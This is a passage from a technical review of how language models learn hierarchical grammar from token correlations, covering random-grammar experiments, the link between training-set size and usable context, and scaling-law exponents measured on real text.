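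The test loss fell in steps, at training-set sizes near the calculated thresholds and to values near the calculated bounds. Cagnetta and Wyart call the agreement qualitative. They also ran the experiment with m = 11, for which the formula gives thresholds of 536, 64,900 and 7.9 million sequences. Their largest training sets had about 4 million sequences, too few to reach the third threshold. For m = 8, the third threshold is only just within that range. Since 4 million sequences are at most 6 per cent of the 67 million possible for m = 8, a third drop within the range can't come from counting whole sequences.

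To test the effective window more directly, Cagnetta and Wyart trained more transformers on the same grammar but gave them only the last t tokens of the context. With one token, the loss went through the first drop and then stayed level however much data they added. With three tokens, it dropped twice. The later drops therefore cannot come from better use of nearby tokens, because they don't occur in networks that receive only those tokens.

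The evidence for the dependence on m comes from convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring positions using the same weights everywhere. When Cagnetta and Wyart divided the training-set sizes by P_1, the first steps of the curves for different m coincided. Dividing by P_2 made the second steps coincide. This supports the factors m and m³ in the first two thresholds. The formula was less accurate about the size of the first threshold, which grew in proportion to the context length, a factor the formula doesn't include. This growth would be expected if the network first has to learn which of its inputs matter. Convolutional networks also reached the third step with less data than the formula predicts, because they can apply a rule learned at one position to all the others.

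### Probing for hidden symbols

The loss can't show whether a network represents the hidden symbols, so Cagnetta and Wyart altered the input in two ways and measured how much the internal activations changed. First, they kept a hidden symbol but drew a new rule for it, which might replace "a b" with "c c". Second, they replaced the hidden symbol itself. Both alterations change the same group of tokens. If a layer represents only the hidden symbol, its activations should change under the second alteration but not the first.

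The experiment used four-layer convolutional networks in which each unit corresponds to a node of the tree, on a grammar with v = 16, m = 4, s = 2 and L = 4. For small training sets, the two alterations changed the activations by about the same amount. As the training set grew, the ratio of the change caused by the first alteration to that caused by the second fell from about 1 to about 0, first for low-level symbols and then for higher ones. (The paper's formula defines these quantities as similarities, but the reported ratios only make sense for changes.) The ratios fell at the same training-set sizes as the steps in the loss.

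The caption matches the level-ℓ symbol with P_ℓ, but the argument about pairs implies P_(ℓ+1), because the nearest pair outside the last token's own pair shares no ancestor with that token below level 2. Cagnetta and colleagues later renumbered the thresholds so that the first is the one for recovering level-1 symbols.

Only layers above the ℓ-th became insensitive to changes of rule at level ℓ. Grouping synonyms requires a nonlinear operation, but before its nonlinearity, the first layer can only add contributions from separate tokens. For one unit to give all four synonyms of each of the 16 symbols the same value, its 32 weights would have to satisfy 48 conditions, which is generally impossible. Stacked layers of factored attention are similarly limited because each layer can represent only pairwise interactions.

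Unlike a convolutional network that matches the tree, a transformer has no obvious place for each hidden symbol. In the 2025 experiments, Cagnetta and colleagues applied the same probes to four-layer transformers during training on fresh sequences. At the first sharp drop in the loss, the last layer became insensitive to every alteration except a change of the penultimate token. It then became sensitive to replacements of hidden symbols, one level after another. Each time, a new choice of rule also disturbed the activations, but this effect mostly disappeared once the transition was over. This is what one would expect if the transformer first starts to use a more distant group of tokens and then learns which variants of that group are equivalent.

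### What has no proof yet

The argument shows that a learner could find the hidden symbols through correlations, and how much data that would take, but not that gradient descent does this. Cagnetta and Wyart say they have no proof of a connection between the strategy and the data requirements of trained networks. Such a proof would have to track the weights of a deep network during training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a doctoral thesis that builds on the same model, calls this a critical open problem.

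The nearest mathematical result is for classification, where the network receives the whole sequence and predicts its root. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove that gradient descent can train a deep convolutional network to do this with roughly m^L sequences, under mild conditions on the rules. Their proof relies on correlations between the label and the lower levels of the tree, much as Cagnetta and Wyart's argument relies on correlations with the last token. But their network already groups the tokens as the tree does, and they train it one layer at a time, whereas a transformer has to learn the grouping and its layers are normally trained together.

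The experiments support the theory but don't prove it, because networks that found the hidden symbols another way could produce the same steps and pass the same probes. A better test is to remove the correlations but keep the tree. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) cites such a result for classification, in which tuning the rules to remove the correlations relevant to the task makes learning virtually impossible for long inputs. The earlier four-token grammar with plus and minus signs is a small example for next-token prediction. It has a tree, but "++", "−−", "+−" and "−+" all have zero correlation with the last token, so a network can't use those correlations to group them. Both cases support the view that networks depend on the correlations, but they don't establish that a transformer uses them in the order, or with the amount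 of data, that the theory predicts.

The sharp steps also depend on the grammar being simple. Its tree never changes shape, all its rules are equally likely, and every group of siblings has only one possible parent. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) also reports stages for trees of varying shape, but does not establish how much data each stage requires. Real text has none of these regularities, though its correlations weaken with distance. Cagnetta and Wyart conjecture that this weakening is enough for the training-set size to limit the usable context, and they tested this on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles.

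## Training-set size and usable context in real text

Real text has no fixed tree, so its correlations should weaken gradually instead of in steps. A language model's effective context window should then lengthen smoothly as the training set grows, at a rate one can calculate from the correlations.

### The character-level test of 2024

Cagnetta and Wyart first tested this idea on characters. They used two datasets, a selection of lines from Shakespeare's plays and the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103. They treated each character as a token and cut the text into blocks of t + 1 characters. For each t, they trained BERT-style transformers on increasing amounts of text to predict the last character of a block from the t before it. The networks had three layers for Shakespeare and six for Wikipedia, and adding layers or attention heads didn't change the results.

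In Shakespeare, the typical correlation between two characters fell roughly as t^(−β), with β ≈ 1.4. By the same argument as for the random grammar, the effective context window is then

t* ∝ P^(1/(2β)) = P^(1/2.8)

Doubling the window therefore takes 2^2.8 ≈ 7 times as much text. For Wikipedia, 2β was about 3.1, so doubling the window takes 8.6 times as much.

As this suggests, the loss for each t fell as a power of P and then levelled off, at a training-set size that grew with t. The curves for different t coincided once Cagnetta and Wyart divided P by t^(2β) and the loss by t^(−2αβ), where α is the exponent with which the loss falls when the context is long. They took β from the correlations but α (about 0.095 for Wikipedia) from the loss curves themselves, so they could predict the training-set size at which a curve would level off, but not how steeply it would fall before that.

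### A formula for the slope of the loss curve

Two years later, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues derived the slope as well, by measuring how much each additional token of context can lower the loss. Their n-gram loss, L_n, is a model's average loss at positions with exactly n preceding tokens. Despite the name, the model is an ordinary transformer and doesn't count n-grams. If its maximum context is T, its overall loss is the average of L_1 to L_T. No model can push L_n below the conditional entropy H_n.

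The theory assumes two power laws:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

‖C(n)‖ ∝ n^(−β)

H_∞ is the entropy rate, the uncertainty about the next token that remains even with unlimited context. ‖C(n)‖ is the strength of the correlations between tokens n positions apart. Cagnetta and colleagues measure it by the largest singular value of the correlation table, which is the strength of the table's strongest pattern, such as one group of tokens tending to follow another. The root mean square used in 2024 decays in the same way. The power law for the entropy is a version of Hilberg's 1990 hypothesis about the entropy of long texts.

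As in the earlier work, comparing these correlations with the sampling noise in P training tokens gives a threshold of P_n ∝ n^(2β) for using a token n positions back, and an effective context window of

n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β))

Suppose that the model makes the best possible use of the tokens inside this window and ignores everything beyond it. At every position with at least n* preceding tokens, its loss is then H at n = n*(P). If T is much larger than n*, almost all positions qualify (94 per cent of them for a window of 30 tokens and a context of 512). Inserting the window into the power law for the entropy gives

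L(P) − H_∞ ∝ n*(P)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The exponent α = γ/(2β) depends only on the text. The formula omits the constants, so it gives how fast the number of tokens a model needs grows with the window, but not how many it needs for a window of 20.

Pair correlations determine when a model can use a context of n tokens, but H_n depends on all the information in those tokens taken together. For real text, the theory therefore assumes that once a model can detect pairs at distance n, it soon learns to combine the distant token with nearer ones, so a longer range and a higher interaction order become available together. The product reviews with smiling and frowning faces violate this assumption. Their pair correlations are zero, so the theory would predict that the model never uses the context.

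### Measuring the two exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories and WikiText-103, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They measured β by counting token pairs. For TinyStories, they fitted a line to 15 distances from 1 to 200 tokens, a range within which most of the stories end, and found β = 0.88 ± 0.06. In WikiText the decay changes slope at around 32 tokens, so they used only six distances up to that point and found β = 0.94 ± 0.16. Both datasets also have a bump near a distance of ten tokens, which the fits do not capture.

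With these values, doubling the window takes 3.4 times as many training tokens in TinyStories and 3.7 times as many in WikiText, about half the factor for character-level Shakespeare. Many correlations between characters reflect spelling and so end with the word, which probably makes them decay faster. The greater length of tokens can't explain the difference, because changing the unit of distance doesn't change an exponent.

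Any given long context appears too rarely to estimate γ by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues used trained models instead. A model's L_n is an upper bound on H_n that gets tighter with more training data. Where L_n stopped falling as P grew, they used it as an estimate of H_n.

For TinyStories, a line fitted to the points from n = 1 to 16 on logarithmic axes gave γ = 0.325 ± 0.003. WikiText was harder to fit because only the first few values of L_n had clearly converged. Its central estimate of γ = 0.265 comes from three points, and the error of ±0.016 comes from a fit to four points. An earlier study that estimated entropies by compressing text, mostly news articles, found 0.23 for characters. The levels at which the Wikipedia curves of 2024 flattened imply about 0.29.

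To check whether γ is a property of the text, the researchers repeated the measurement with other models, including GPT-2-style transformers with two ways of encoding position, a LLaMA-style transformer, Mamba, and infini-gram, which predicts from counts of long runs of tokens. All of them approached the same curve.

The basic GPT-2-style model had 12 layers and 98 million parameters. For WikiText, Cagnetta and colleagues also tried models with 274 million and 600 million parameters. They trained a separate model for each training-set size, usually for 8 to 20 passes over the data, tuned the learning rate, batch size and other settings each time, and checked whether a larger model would do better. They wanted the amount of data to be the only limit on the loss, but they searched less thoroughly for good settings on the largest datasets.

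### Predicted and observed learning curves

For TinyStories, the formula gives

α = 0.325/(2 × 0.88) ≈ 0.185

Ten times as much data should lengthen the window by a factor of 10^(1/1.76) ≈ 3.7. The excess loss, which is the part above H_∞, should then fall to 3.7^(−0.325) ≈ 0.65 of its earlier value. Halving it should take about 43 times as much data. For WikiText, α is about 0.141, so ten times the data should leave 72 per cent of the excess loss, and halving it should take about 137 times as much data.

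To compare this with experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues took the lowest loss at each training-set size P among models with different maximum contexts, because a long context is hard to train on little data and a short one eventually limits how much text the model can use. They then fitted a straight line to the first m points on logarithmic axes.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
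| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α = γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted α, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted α, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Fitted α, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

The fitted ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and all of them overlap with the prediction. The result for TinyStories is more convincing than the one for WikiText, where the uncertainty in β is so large that the formula would have been consistent with any exponent from about 0.12 to 0.17.

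The midpoint of the TinyStories interval falls from 0.186 to 0.162 as the fit includes more data, so the curve flattens. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this once the window approaches the maximum context. The curve would also flatten if the loss were approaching H_∞, which a straight line on logarithmic axes doesn't account for.

The n-gram losses provide a more demanding test, because the theory predicts how entire curves are related:

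L_n(P) = n^(−γ) ℓ(P/n^(2β))

where ℓ is the same function for every n. Take the TinyStories curves for 8 and 32 tokens of context. The threshold should rise by a factor of 4^1.76 ≈ 11.5 and the loss should shrink by a factor of 4^(−0.325) ≈ 0.64. If one moves the 8-token curve to 11.5 times as much data and multiplies its height by 0.64, it should therefore lie on top of the 32-token curve.

After this rescaling, the curves coincided closely for models with maximum contexts from 64 to 512 tokens on TinyStories, and of 128 and 512 tokens on WikiText. Cagnetta and colleagues judged the match by eye. It worsened when they used values of β outside the measured range, or values of γ outside 0.31 to 0.34 for TinyStories or 0.23 to 0.30 for WikiText.

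The LLaMA-style model on TinyStories was an exception. Its curves coincided best for β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. With β = 0.65, the formula gives a loss exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall loss fell at a rate compatible with 0.185. So no single value of β fits both results for this model. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the limited range of the data may explain this.

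Even with the largest training sets in these experiments, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, enough for a few sentences and their syntax. On WikiText, the curves for more than 32 tokens of context hardly bend. Leading language models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of over 100,000, and the experiments don't establish whether usable context still limits the loss at that scale.

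### How fast a model learns inside the window

The derivation assumed that a model makes the best possible use of every token in its window. In practice there is some error left, and an appendix to the paper works out how much it matters. Knowing the n-th token back is worth H_(n−1) − H_n, which is proportional to n^(−γ−1). Suppose that past the threshold P_n, the part of this benefit that the model still misses shrinks as (P_n/P)^δ. The total error inside the window is then

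E(P) ∝ Σ n^(−γ−1) (n^(2β)/P)^δ, summed over n from 1 to n*(P)

If δ is greater than γ/(2β), most of the sum comes from tokens near the edge of the window, which the model has only just begun to use. The sum then falls as P^(−γ/(2β)), the same rate as before, so the errors change the constant but not the exponent. If δ is smaller than γ/(2β), nearby tokens contribute most and the sum falls only as P^(−δ). In general,

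α = min(δ, γ/(2β))

A model in the slow case extends its window faster than it learns to use what is in it.

Cagnetta and colleagues estimated δ from the n-gram losses of a GPT-2-style model on TinyStories, for n up to 12. They used only training sets at least ten times larger than the threshold for each n. At that size, the window covers all n tokens, so any further improvement must come from using them better. They tried values of H_n in steps of 0.01, kept the one that brought L_n − H_n closest to a straight line on logarithmic axes, and took the slope as δ. The estimated δ was greater than 0.185 for every n.

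The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the estimates of δ come from losses with a floor subtracted, whereas 0.185 comes from an entropy curve with nothing subtracted. Subtracting a positive floor from a falling curve makes its slope on logarithmic axes steeper, so if H_∞ is well above zero, subtracting it would raise the exponent that δ has to exceed.

Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks, n-gram models, and kernel methods, which compare contexts by a fixed measure of similarity. In a counting model, for example, going from one token of context to three multiplies the number of possible contexts by 67 million, while the threshold for detecting pairs in TinyStories rises only sevenfold. The model would therefore have enough data to detect the third token's correlations long before it could use all three tokens together.

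The exponent γ/(2β) is also not a limit for every possible learner. On random grammars, convolutional networks need less data than the pair correlations suggest, and Cagnetta and colleagues raise the possibility that some other architecture could also improve faster with data on real text.

### The floor under the loss

Leaving out the irreducible loss affects more than the comparison with δ. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) argue in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that this omission can make a fitted scaling exponent less than half its true value. When they refitted the losses of six Pythia models of different sizes with an irreducible-loss term, the exponent nearly doubled and the squared error of the fit fell almost tenfold.

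A made-up entropy curve, H_n = 1 + 2n^(−0.6) nats, shows the effect. The curve falls from 3 at n = 1 to 1.38 at n = 16, and a straight line through these two points on logarithmic axes has an exponent of 0.28 instead of 0.6. Extended to n = 1,000, the line predicts 0.43 nats, although the true value is 1.03 and the curve never falls below 1.

The predicted and observed exponents can agree despite this error. If L(P) equals H at n = n*(P), the floor flattens the entropy curve and the loss curve in the same proportion. In the example, with β = 0.88, the loss exponent would appear to be 0.16 instead of 0.34, and the formula would also predict 0.16 from the flattened entropy curve. The match on TinyStories is therefore good evidence that more data helps by lengthening the window, but much weaker evidence that the exponent of 0.185 would hold for larger training sets.

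Barkeshli and colleagues found much larger data exponents for real text when they included a floor in the fit. On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the average exponent ranged from 0.36 to 0.51 depending on the network and its settings. In their reanalysis of the runs behind DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, the average was 0.41. The floor is only one possible reason these exponents differ from 0.14 and 0.185. The group's own networks had only two or four layers and were trained for a single pass over the data, so the number of training steps grew with the training set. The measured slope therefore combines the effects of more data and longer training.

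The entropy of text also may not follow a power law. According to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), entropy estimates converge so slowly that the observed scaling might result from limited text length. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used language models to estimate the conditional entropy of English texts, which in many cases was still falling at contexts of about 10,000 characters. Cagnetta and colleagues object that a model tested on text from outside its training corpus need not converge to that text's entropy. But if the decline does continue that far, a fit to the first 16 tokens covers only a small part of the curve.

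*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers another reason for the slow decline in entropy. As the context gets longer, a predictor becomes more certain about which of many possible grammars produced the text. The resulting formula fits most measured curves very well, but for the Qwen and Llama models the entropy at first seems to fall faster than a power law. The estimates of γ come from the start of the curve, where such a departure would affect them most.

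The measured β may also not describe how correlations decay at long range. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), the mutual information between two tokens, a measure of their total dependence, falls from about 2 bits for neighbours to between 0.1 and 0.5 bits at a distance of 512. When correlations are weak, mutual information is roughly proportional to their square, so it should have fallen by a factor of tens of thousands if β stayed near 0.9 over the whole distance. Small samples tend to inflate estimates of mutual information, which may explain part of the gap. If the rest is real, correlations decay more slowly at long range, and the window would eventually grow faster with data than expected from the measured β.

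### Power-law loss curves without power-law data

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on data without power laws. They connected about 8,000 nodes at random with 50,000 links and generated sequences by moving repeatedly from the current node to a neighbour, with each neighbour equally likely. The next node depends only on the current one, and correlations decay exponentially with distance along the sequence. The loss still fell towards its floor as a power of the number of training tokens, with an average exponent of 0.75. The best exponential curve had about 24 times the squared error of this fit.

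In the random walk, one token of context contains all the useful information, so the model can improve only by learning the step probabilities more accurately, not by using a longer window. In terms of the window theory, the random walk's loss curve measures only δ. A power law in the loss is therefore not evidence for a growing window, and the theory depends instead on the matching exponents, the coinciding n-gram curves, and the levelling-off of short-context models.

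Barkeshli and colleagues then used increasingly realistic data: sequences sampled from a bigram model of FineWeb-Edu, sequences sampled from one- and two-layer transformers trained on FineWeb-Edu, and finally the text itself. The floors are their entropy estimates for each kind of data.

| Training data | Data exponent | Estimated floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram text | 0.55 | 5.40 |
| Samples from a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 4.04 |
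| Samples from a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 3.81 |
| Real text | 0.41 | 3.18 |

All four exponents come from two-layer transformers with a context of 50 tokens and the same type of training. The exponent for bigram text estimates δ for the nearest token. It is larger than the exponent for real text, as it should be if the window is what limits learning from real text. Since both fits include a floor, this comparison is fairer than the one on TinyStories, but the margin is much smaller. Across network sizes, the exponents had a standard deviation of 0.05 for bigram text and 0.09 for real text. Barkeshli and colleagues removed all bigrams that occurred five times or fewer to keep the computation manageable. Including these slowly learned pairs could have lowered the exponent for bigram text.

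*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) gives a competing explanation in which rare words are central. Dębowski derives Heaps' law, by which the number of different words grows as a power of text length, from Zipf's law. Heaps' law leads to Hilberg's power law for the entropy, which leads to a power law for the loss. As in the window theory, the exponent comes from the text, but the derivation doesn't use the decay of correlations with distance. Cagnetta and colleagues consider the underlying model highly stylised and doubt that it captures long-range dependencies.

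On TinyStories, the losses at short contexts converge early. This favours the usable context window over rare words as the main limit, because a model limited by rare words should keep improving at short contexts as it sees more of those words. But TinyStories has a deliberately small vocabulary, so rare words have less influence there than in most text. On WikiText, which has many names and technical terms, only the losses for the first few tokens of context had clearly converged. Distant tokens may not yet have passed their thresholds, or the model may still have been learning rare words at short range. Cagnetta and colleagues measured δ only on TinyStories, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations for WikiText.

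## Convolutional networks and grammars with other tree shapes

On random grammars, convolutional networks reach the later steps in the loss with less data than the theory predicts. The theory's thresholds, for both random grammars and real text, come from correlations in the data, as if every network had to rely on the same ones. The network itself must therefore also have some influence on the stages. Cagnetta and colleagues explained this difference in 2025, and later work varied the shape of the tree and the prediction target.

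### Counting the rules between a group and its target

A learner recognises synonyms, groups of tokens that the same symbol can produce, by their correlations with a target such as the last token. Each rule on the path between a group and the target multiplies the number of sequences needed by m, the number of rules per symbol. For a path of r rules, the threshold is

P = v·m^r/(1 − f)

where v is the vocabulary size and f the fraction of possible strings that the grammar uses.

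In a sequence of eight tokens with two children per rule, three rules lie on the path from the pair in positions 5 and 6 to the last token: the one that produced that pair, the one that produced the parents of that pair and of the pair in positions 7 and 8, and the one that produced the last token. The path from the pair in positions 1 and 2, or 3 and 4, has five rules. A learner that treats every position separately has to learn the same synonyms again at these earlier positions, from much weaker correlations.

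But the grammar uses the same rules at every position of a level. A learner could therefore apply the grouping from positions 5–6 to the first four tokens to get two level-1 symbols, then compare this pair with the last token. This shortens the path from five rules to four.

A convolutional network applies the grouping everywhere automatically. Each layer moves one small set of weights, called a filter, along the sequence. In these experiments the filter covers s positions and moves s positions at a time, so it always covers exactly one group of siblings. A transformer also uses the same weight matrices at every position, but its attention can combine any tokens, and the architecture doesn't specify which ones form a group. The theory assumes that the transformer learns the synonyms at each distance separately.

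To recover all hidden symbols up to level ℓ, the two architectures should then need

transformer: P = v·m^(2ℓ+1)/(1 − f)

convolutional network: P = v·m^(ℓ+2)/(1 − f)

For v = 24, m = 6 and s = 2, f is ¼, and a tree with four levels gives these thresholds:

| Step in the loss | Hidden symbols needed | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 192 | 192 |
| 2 | level 1 | 6,912 | 6,912 |
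| 3 | levels 1 and 2 | 248,832 | 41,472 |
| 4 | levels 1 to 3 | 8.96 million | 248,832 |

The convolutional network's advantage over the transformer starts at the third step and grows by a factor of m with each level. The exponent with which the excess loss falls as data grows also doubles, from log(1/f)/(2 log m) for the transformer to log(1/f)/log m for the convolutional network. With v = 16 and m = 4, the exponents are ½ and 1, so the transformer needs four times as much data to halve its excess loss, while the convolutional network needs twice as much.

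### Measured curves and a control without shared weights

Cagnetta and colleagues trained four-layer networks of both kinds on four-level grammars, using 128 new sequences at each step. With v = 16 and m = 4, both networks went through the same stages in the same order, but the convolutional network's loss fell much faster. After they subtracted the floor, both curves declined at about the predicted rates. The prediction for convolutional networks also held for other values of v and m.

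The transformer was trained with Adam and the convolutional network with plain SGD, so the researchers also trained a transformer with SGD. It learned more slowly than with Adam by a constant factor, but its excess loss declined with the same exponent. The choice of optimiser therefore doesn't explain the difference between the architectures.

Because every step used new sequences, these curves alone can't show whether convolutional networks need fewer examples or just train faster. The networks' advantage in the 2024 experiments, which used training sets of fixed size, suggests that they need fewer examples.

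Convolutional networks differ from transformers in locality, since each unit receives only one group of neighbours, and in weight sharing. To separate the effects of these differences, Cagnetta and colleagues trained locally connected networks, which have the same layout as convolutional networks but separate weights at each position. On the grammar in the table, these networks took the first two steps at about the same time as convolutional networks, but the third noticeably later and the fourth later still. From the third step on, their curve had the same shape as the transformer's, apart from a constant factor in the number of training steps.

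The curves separate where the formulas predict, which is good evidence that weight sharing causes the faster decline. Locality without weight sharing changed at most the constant. The control doesn't show the effect of weight sharing without locality, though, because every network with shared filters in this comparison also had the grammar's grouping and depth built in.

### Trees whose shape varies

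With a fixed tree, a network doesn't have to infer where one group ends and the next begins. Cagnetta and colleagues suggested that attention might be more useful when these boundaries vary. In *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart gave each hidden symbol m₂ rules with two children and m₃ rules with three. In their experiments, the two kinds of rule were equally likely. Every token is still exactly L rules below the root, which is what "uniform depth" means, but a sentence with three levels can have 8 to 27 tokens. Two levels already allow 12 tree shapes.

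No two symbols at the same level can produce the same pair or the same triple, but a pair can also be part of a triple. If A can produce "a b" and B can produce "a b c", then the string "a b c" may come from B, or from A followed by a group that starts with c. Similarly, in the English sentence "The old man the boats", the first three words look like a phrase until the rest of the sentence shows that "man" is the verb.

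The rest of the sentence usually resolves such local ambiguity, but sometimes a whole sentence has two valid trees with different roots. How often this happens depends on f, here the fraction of possible pairs and triples that the grammar uses. If a typical tree contains N hidden symbols, the number of possible shapes grows as 2^N, and the chance that a wrong shape fits the rules is about f^N. The expected number of wrong trees that fit the rules is therefore about (2f)^N. In deep trees, ambiguity about the root should be rare when f is below ½ and common when it is above. This estimate is rough because it ignores wrong trees that reuse parts of the right one.

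The task is to predict the root symbol from the complete sentence. Parley and colleagues proved that, for large vocabularies, an algorithm can learn the rules from the correlations of the root with adjacent pairs and triples of tokens. It pools each pair's occurrences at all positions. Two adjacent tokens may be siblings, two parts of a triple, or the end of one group and the start of the next, but siblings have by far the strongest correlations with the root. The algorithm keeps the strongly correlated pairs and clusters those that make the same roots more likely. Each cluster represents one hidden symbol.

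If "a b" is a true pair, it gives the triple "a b c" a correlation about as strong as that of a true triple. To correct for this, the algorithm subtracts 1/v times the correlations of "a b" and "b c" from the triple's correlation. If the remainder resembles one of the clusters found from pairs, the triple belongs to that cluster's hidden symbol.

The algorithm then marks every stretch of the sentence that some hidden symbol could have produced, and repeats the procedure with these candidates in place of tokens. Many candidates are wrong, but they contribute very little to the correlations when the vocabulary is large.

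The predicted amount of data is, up to a constant,

P* = (2/p₂²)^(L−1) · v·m₃·m₂^(L−1)

where p₂ is the probability of a two-child rule. The powers of m again come from counting rules. The hardest groups to identify are the triples of tokens at the bottom of the tree, and the strongest path from there to the root has one three-child rule and L − 1 two-child rules. The factor 2/p₂², which is 8 at p₂ = ½, appears because the algorithm pools positions. Only some branches have two children, and the correlations of first and second children partly cancel.

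For v = 16, f = ¼ and three levels, m₂ is 4, m₃ is 64, and the formula gives about a million sentences. Each additional level multiplies this number by 32 and the typical sentence length by 2.5, so the data needed grows roughly as the length to the power 3.8. This is much slower than the exponential growth in the number of possible sentences.

Predicting the root also removes the separate thresholds. The rules just above the tokens are furthest from the root and need the most data, so a training set large enough to reveal them also reveals all the others. The earlier experiments had successive thresholds because the target was a token, which is close to some groups and far from others. Parley and colleagues expect longer-range correlations to become usable one after another in next-token prediction on these grammars too, but they didn't derive the thresholds.

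They first tested the formula on convolutional networks with overlapping filters four positions wide, enough to cover either kind of group. With f = ¼ and three levels, P* is proportional to v⁵, so doubling the vocabulary should take 32 times as much data. The learning curves for different vocabulary sizes coincided when the amount of data was divided by v⁵. At f = 0.6 and 0.8, where many sentences are ambiguous, the loss settled at the lowest value any predictor could reach. With two levels and a large vocabulary, this minimum is about 0.34 nats at f = 0.8.

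For the comparison with transformers, the researchers set f = 1/v, which makes P* proportional to v². They also included a network with separate filters for pairs and triples, so the possible group sizes were built in. For each of the three architectures, the curves for different v coincided after division by v². At three levels, the network with separate filters needed far less data than the transformer, and the ordinary convolutional network was in between. Varying the tree therefore gave attention no advantage here. But f = 1/v means that m₂ is always 1, so the comparison doesn't test the factor m₂^(L−1) in transformers or show whether they would keep pace with convolutional networks when each symbol has several two-child rules.

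### Predicting hidden symbols instead of tokens

Counting rules also explains why the clustering algorithm of Korchinski and colleagues needs v·m³ sequences at any depth. The algorithm's targets move up the tree together with the groups it has to identify, so the path between them has three rules at every level. For the grammar in the table, this gives a threshold of 6,912 sequences for all three levels.

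They also built a neural network on this principle from a stack of identical modules. Each module predicts the symbols in neighbouring groups, clusters the groups that lead to similar predictions, and passes the cluster labels to the next module. The amount of data the network needed grew as m^2.9, with an uncertainty of about 0.4 in the exponent. In a test with v = 16, m = 8 and three children per rule, networks for three to seven levels needed about the same number of sequences. The formula v·m³ gives 8,192 for all of them, while their estimate for learning from tokens, v·m^(L+1), rises from 65,536 at three levels to 268 million at seven.

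Those modules were designed with the grammar in mind, so data2vec, an existing training method for speech, images and text, is a harder test. It uses two copies of a transformer, a student and a teacher. The teacher receives the full sequence, while the student receives it with some tokens hidden, here 15 per cent. The student learns to predict the teacher's internal activations at the hidden positions, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. On four-level grammars, Korchinski and colleagues found that the amount of data needed before a small classifier could read the root from the student's activations grew as m to the power 2.8, again with an uncertainty of about 0.4. The m³ scaling also held when they reused a fixed set of sequences for many passes, so the method needs fewer distinct examples, not just fewer training steps.

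When they trained the same transformer to predict hidden tokens instead, the amount of data it needed grew as m⁵. This matches Cagnetta and colleagues' formula for convolutional networks, v·m^(ℓ+2), at ℓ = 3. Their formula for transformers would give m⁷.

The different tasks may explain this. The transformers in the 2025 experiments predicted only the last token, which is far from most groups. Masked language modelling hides tokens throughout the sequence, so every group is close to some target, and the network can learn the group's synonyms there without transferring them from another position. If so, the task partly caused the transformer's slower progress in 2025. The evidence is limited to one run for each m from 3 to 7. The later transformer was also much larger and had feedforward layers, which the earlier one lacked. Training the same transformer architecture on the same grammar, once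 with each task, would separate the effect of the task from the effects of size and feedforward layers.

When a network predicts hidden symbols, higher levels no longer need larger training sets, but the network still learns the levels in order during training. In data2vec, the activations began to treat synonyms alike at all three levels at about the same number of training sequences. Within a training run, a hidden symbol can't serve as a target until the network represents it. The teacher's activations first carry information about individual tokens, and predicting them leads the student to learn the level-1 symbols. As the teacher's weights follow the student's, the teacher's activations come to include these symbols, and predicting them leads the student to learn the level-2 symbols.

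Korchinski and colleagues derived this sequence by treating training as a series of separate phases and assuming that gradient descent picks up any correlation that stands out from the noise. In their account, a deeper tree requires more phases but no more examples. The stacked network showed the same progression during training. As the clusters in one module became more accurate, the next module's prediction loss fell, and that module then began to form accurate clusters.

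## A tree-structured language followed step by step during training

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, followed this bottom-up progression in an ordinary transformer that predicts masked tokens. For their grammar, one can calculate the best possible prediction for any input, and the prediction that follows from knowing only part of the tree's structure. Comparing the transformer's predictions with a series of these during training indicates how much of the tree it uses at each point.

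### The grammar and its filtered versions

Each tree has four levels of rules with two children per rule, so a sequence has 16 tokens. The same four symbols serve as root, hidden symbols and tokens, and the same rules apply at every level. As in the Random Hierarchy Model, a pair of children has only one possible parent, so the complete sequence determines the whole tree. But here the rule probabilities are drawn from a log-normal distribution, which makes some rules much more common than others. As a result, the correlations between tokens don't fall in visible steps with distance the way they do in the Random Hierarchy Model.

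To remove part of the structure, Garnier-Brun and colleagues filter the tree at a chosen depth k, counted downward from the root. They draw the symbols at that depth independently, given the root, and then apply the normal rules below them. Each of these symbols keeps the probabilities it would have in the full tree with the same root, so filtering changes only how often each combination of symbols occurs.

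| Filter k | Symbols drawn independently, given the root | Tokens per block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (full tree) | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 (the tokens themselves) | 1 |

A made-up grammar with two symbols and sequences of four tokens is small enough to work through by hand. In this grammar, x produces "x x" with probability 0.8 and "y y" with probability 0.2, while y produces "x y" with probability 0.7 and "y x" with probability 0.3. The root is equally likely to be x or y.

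```
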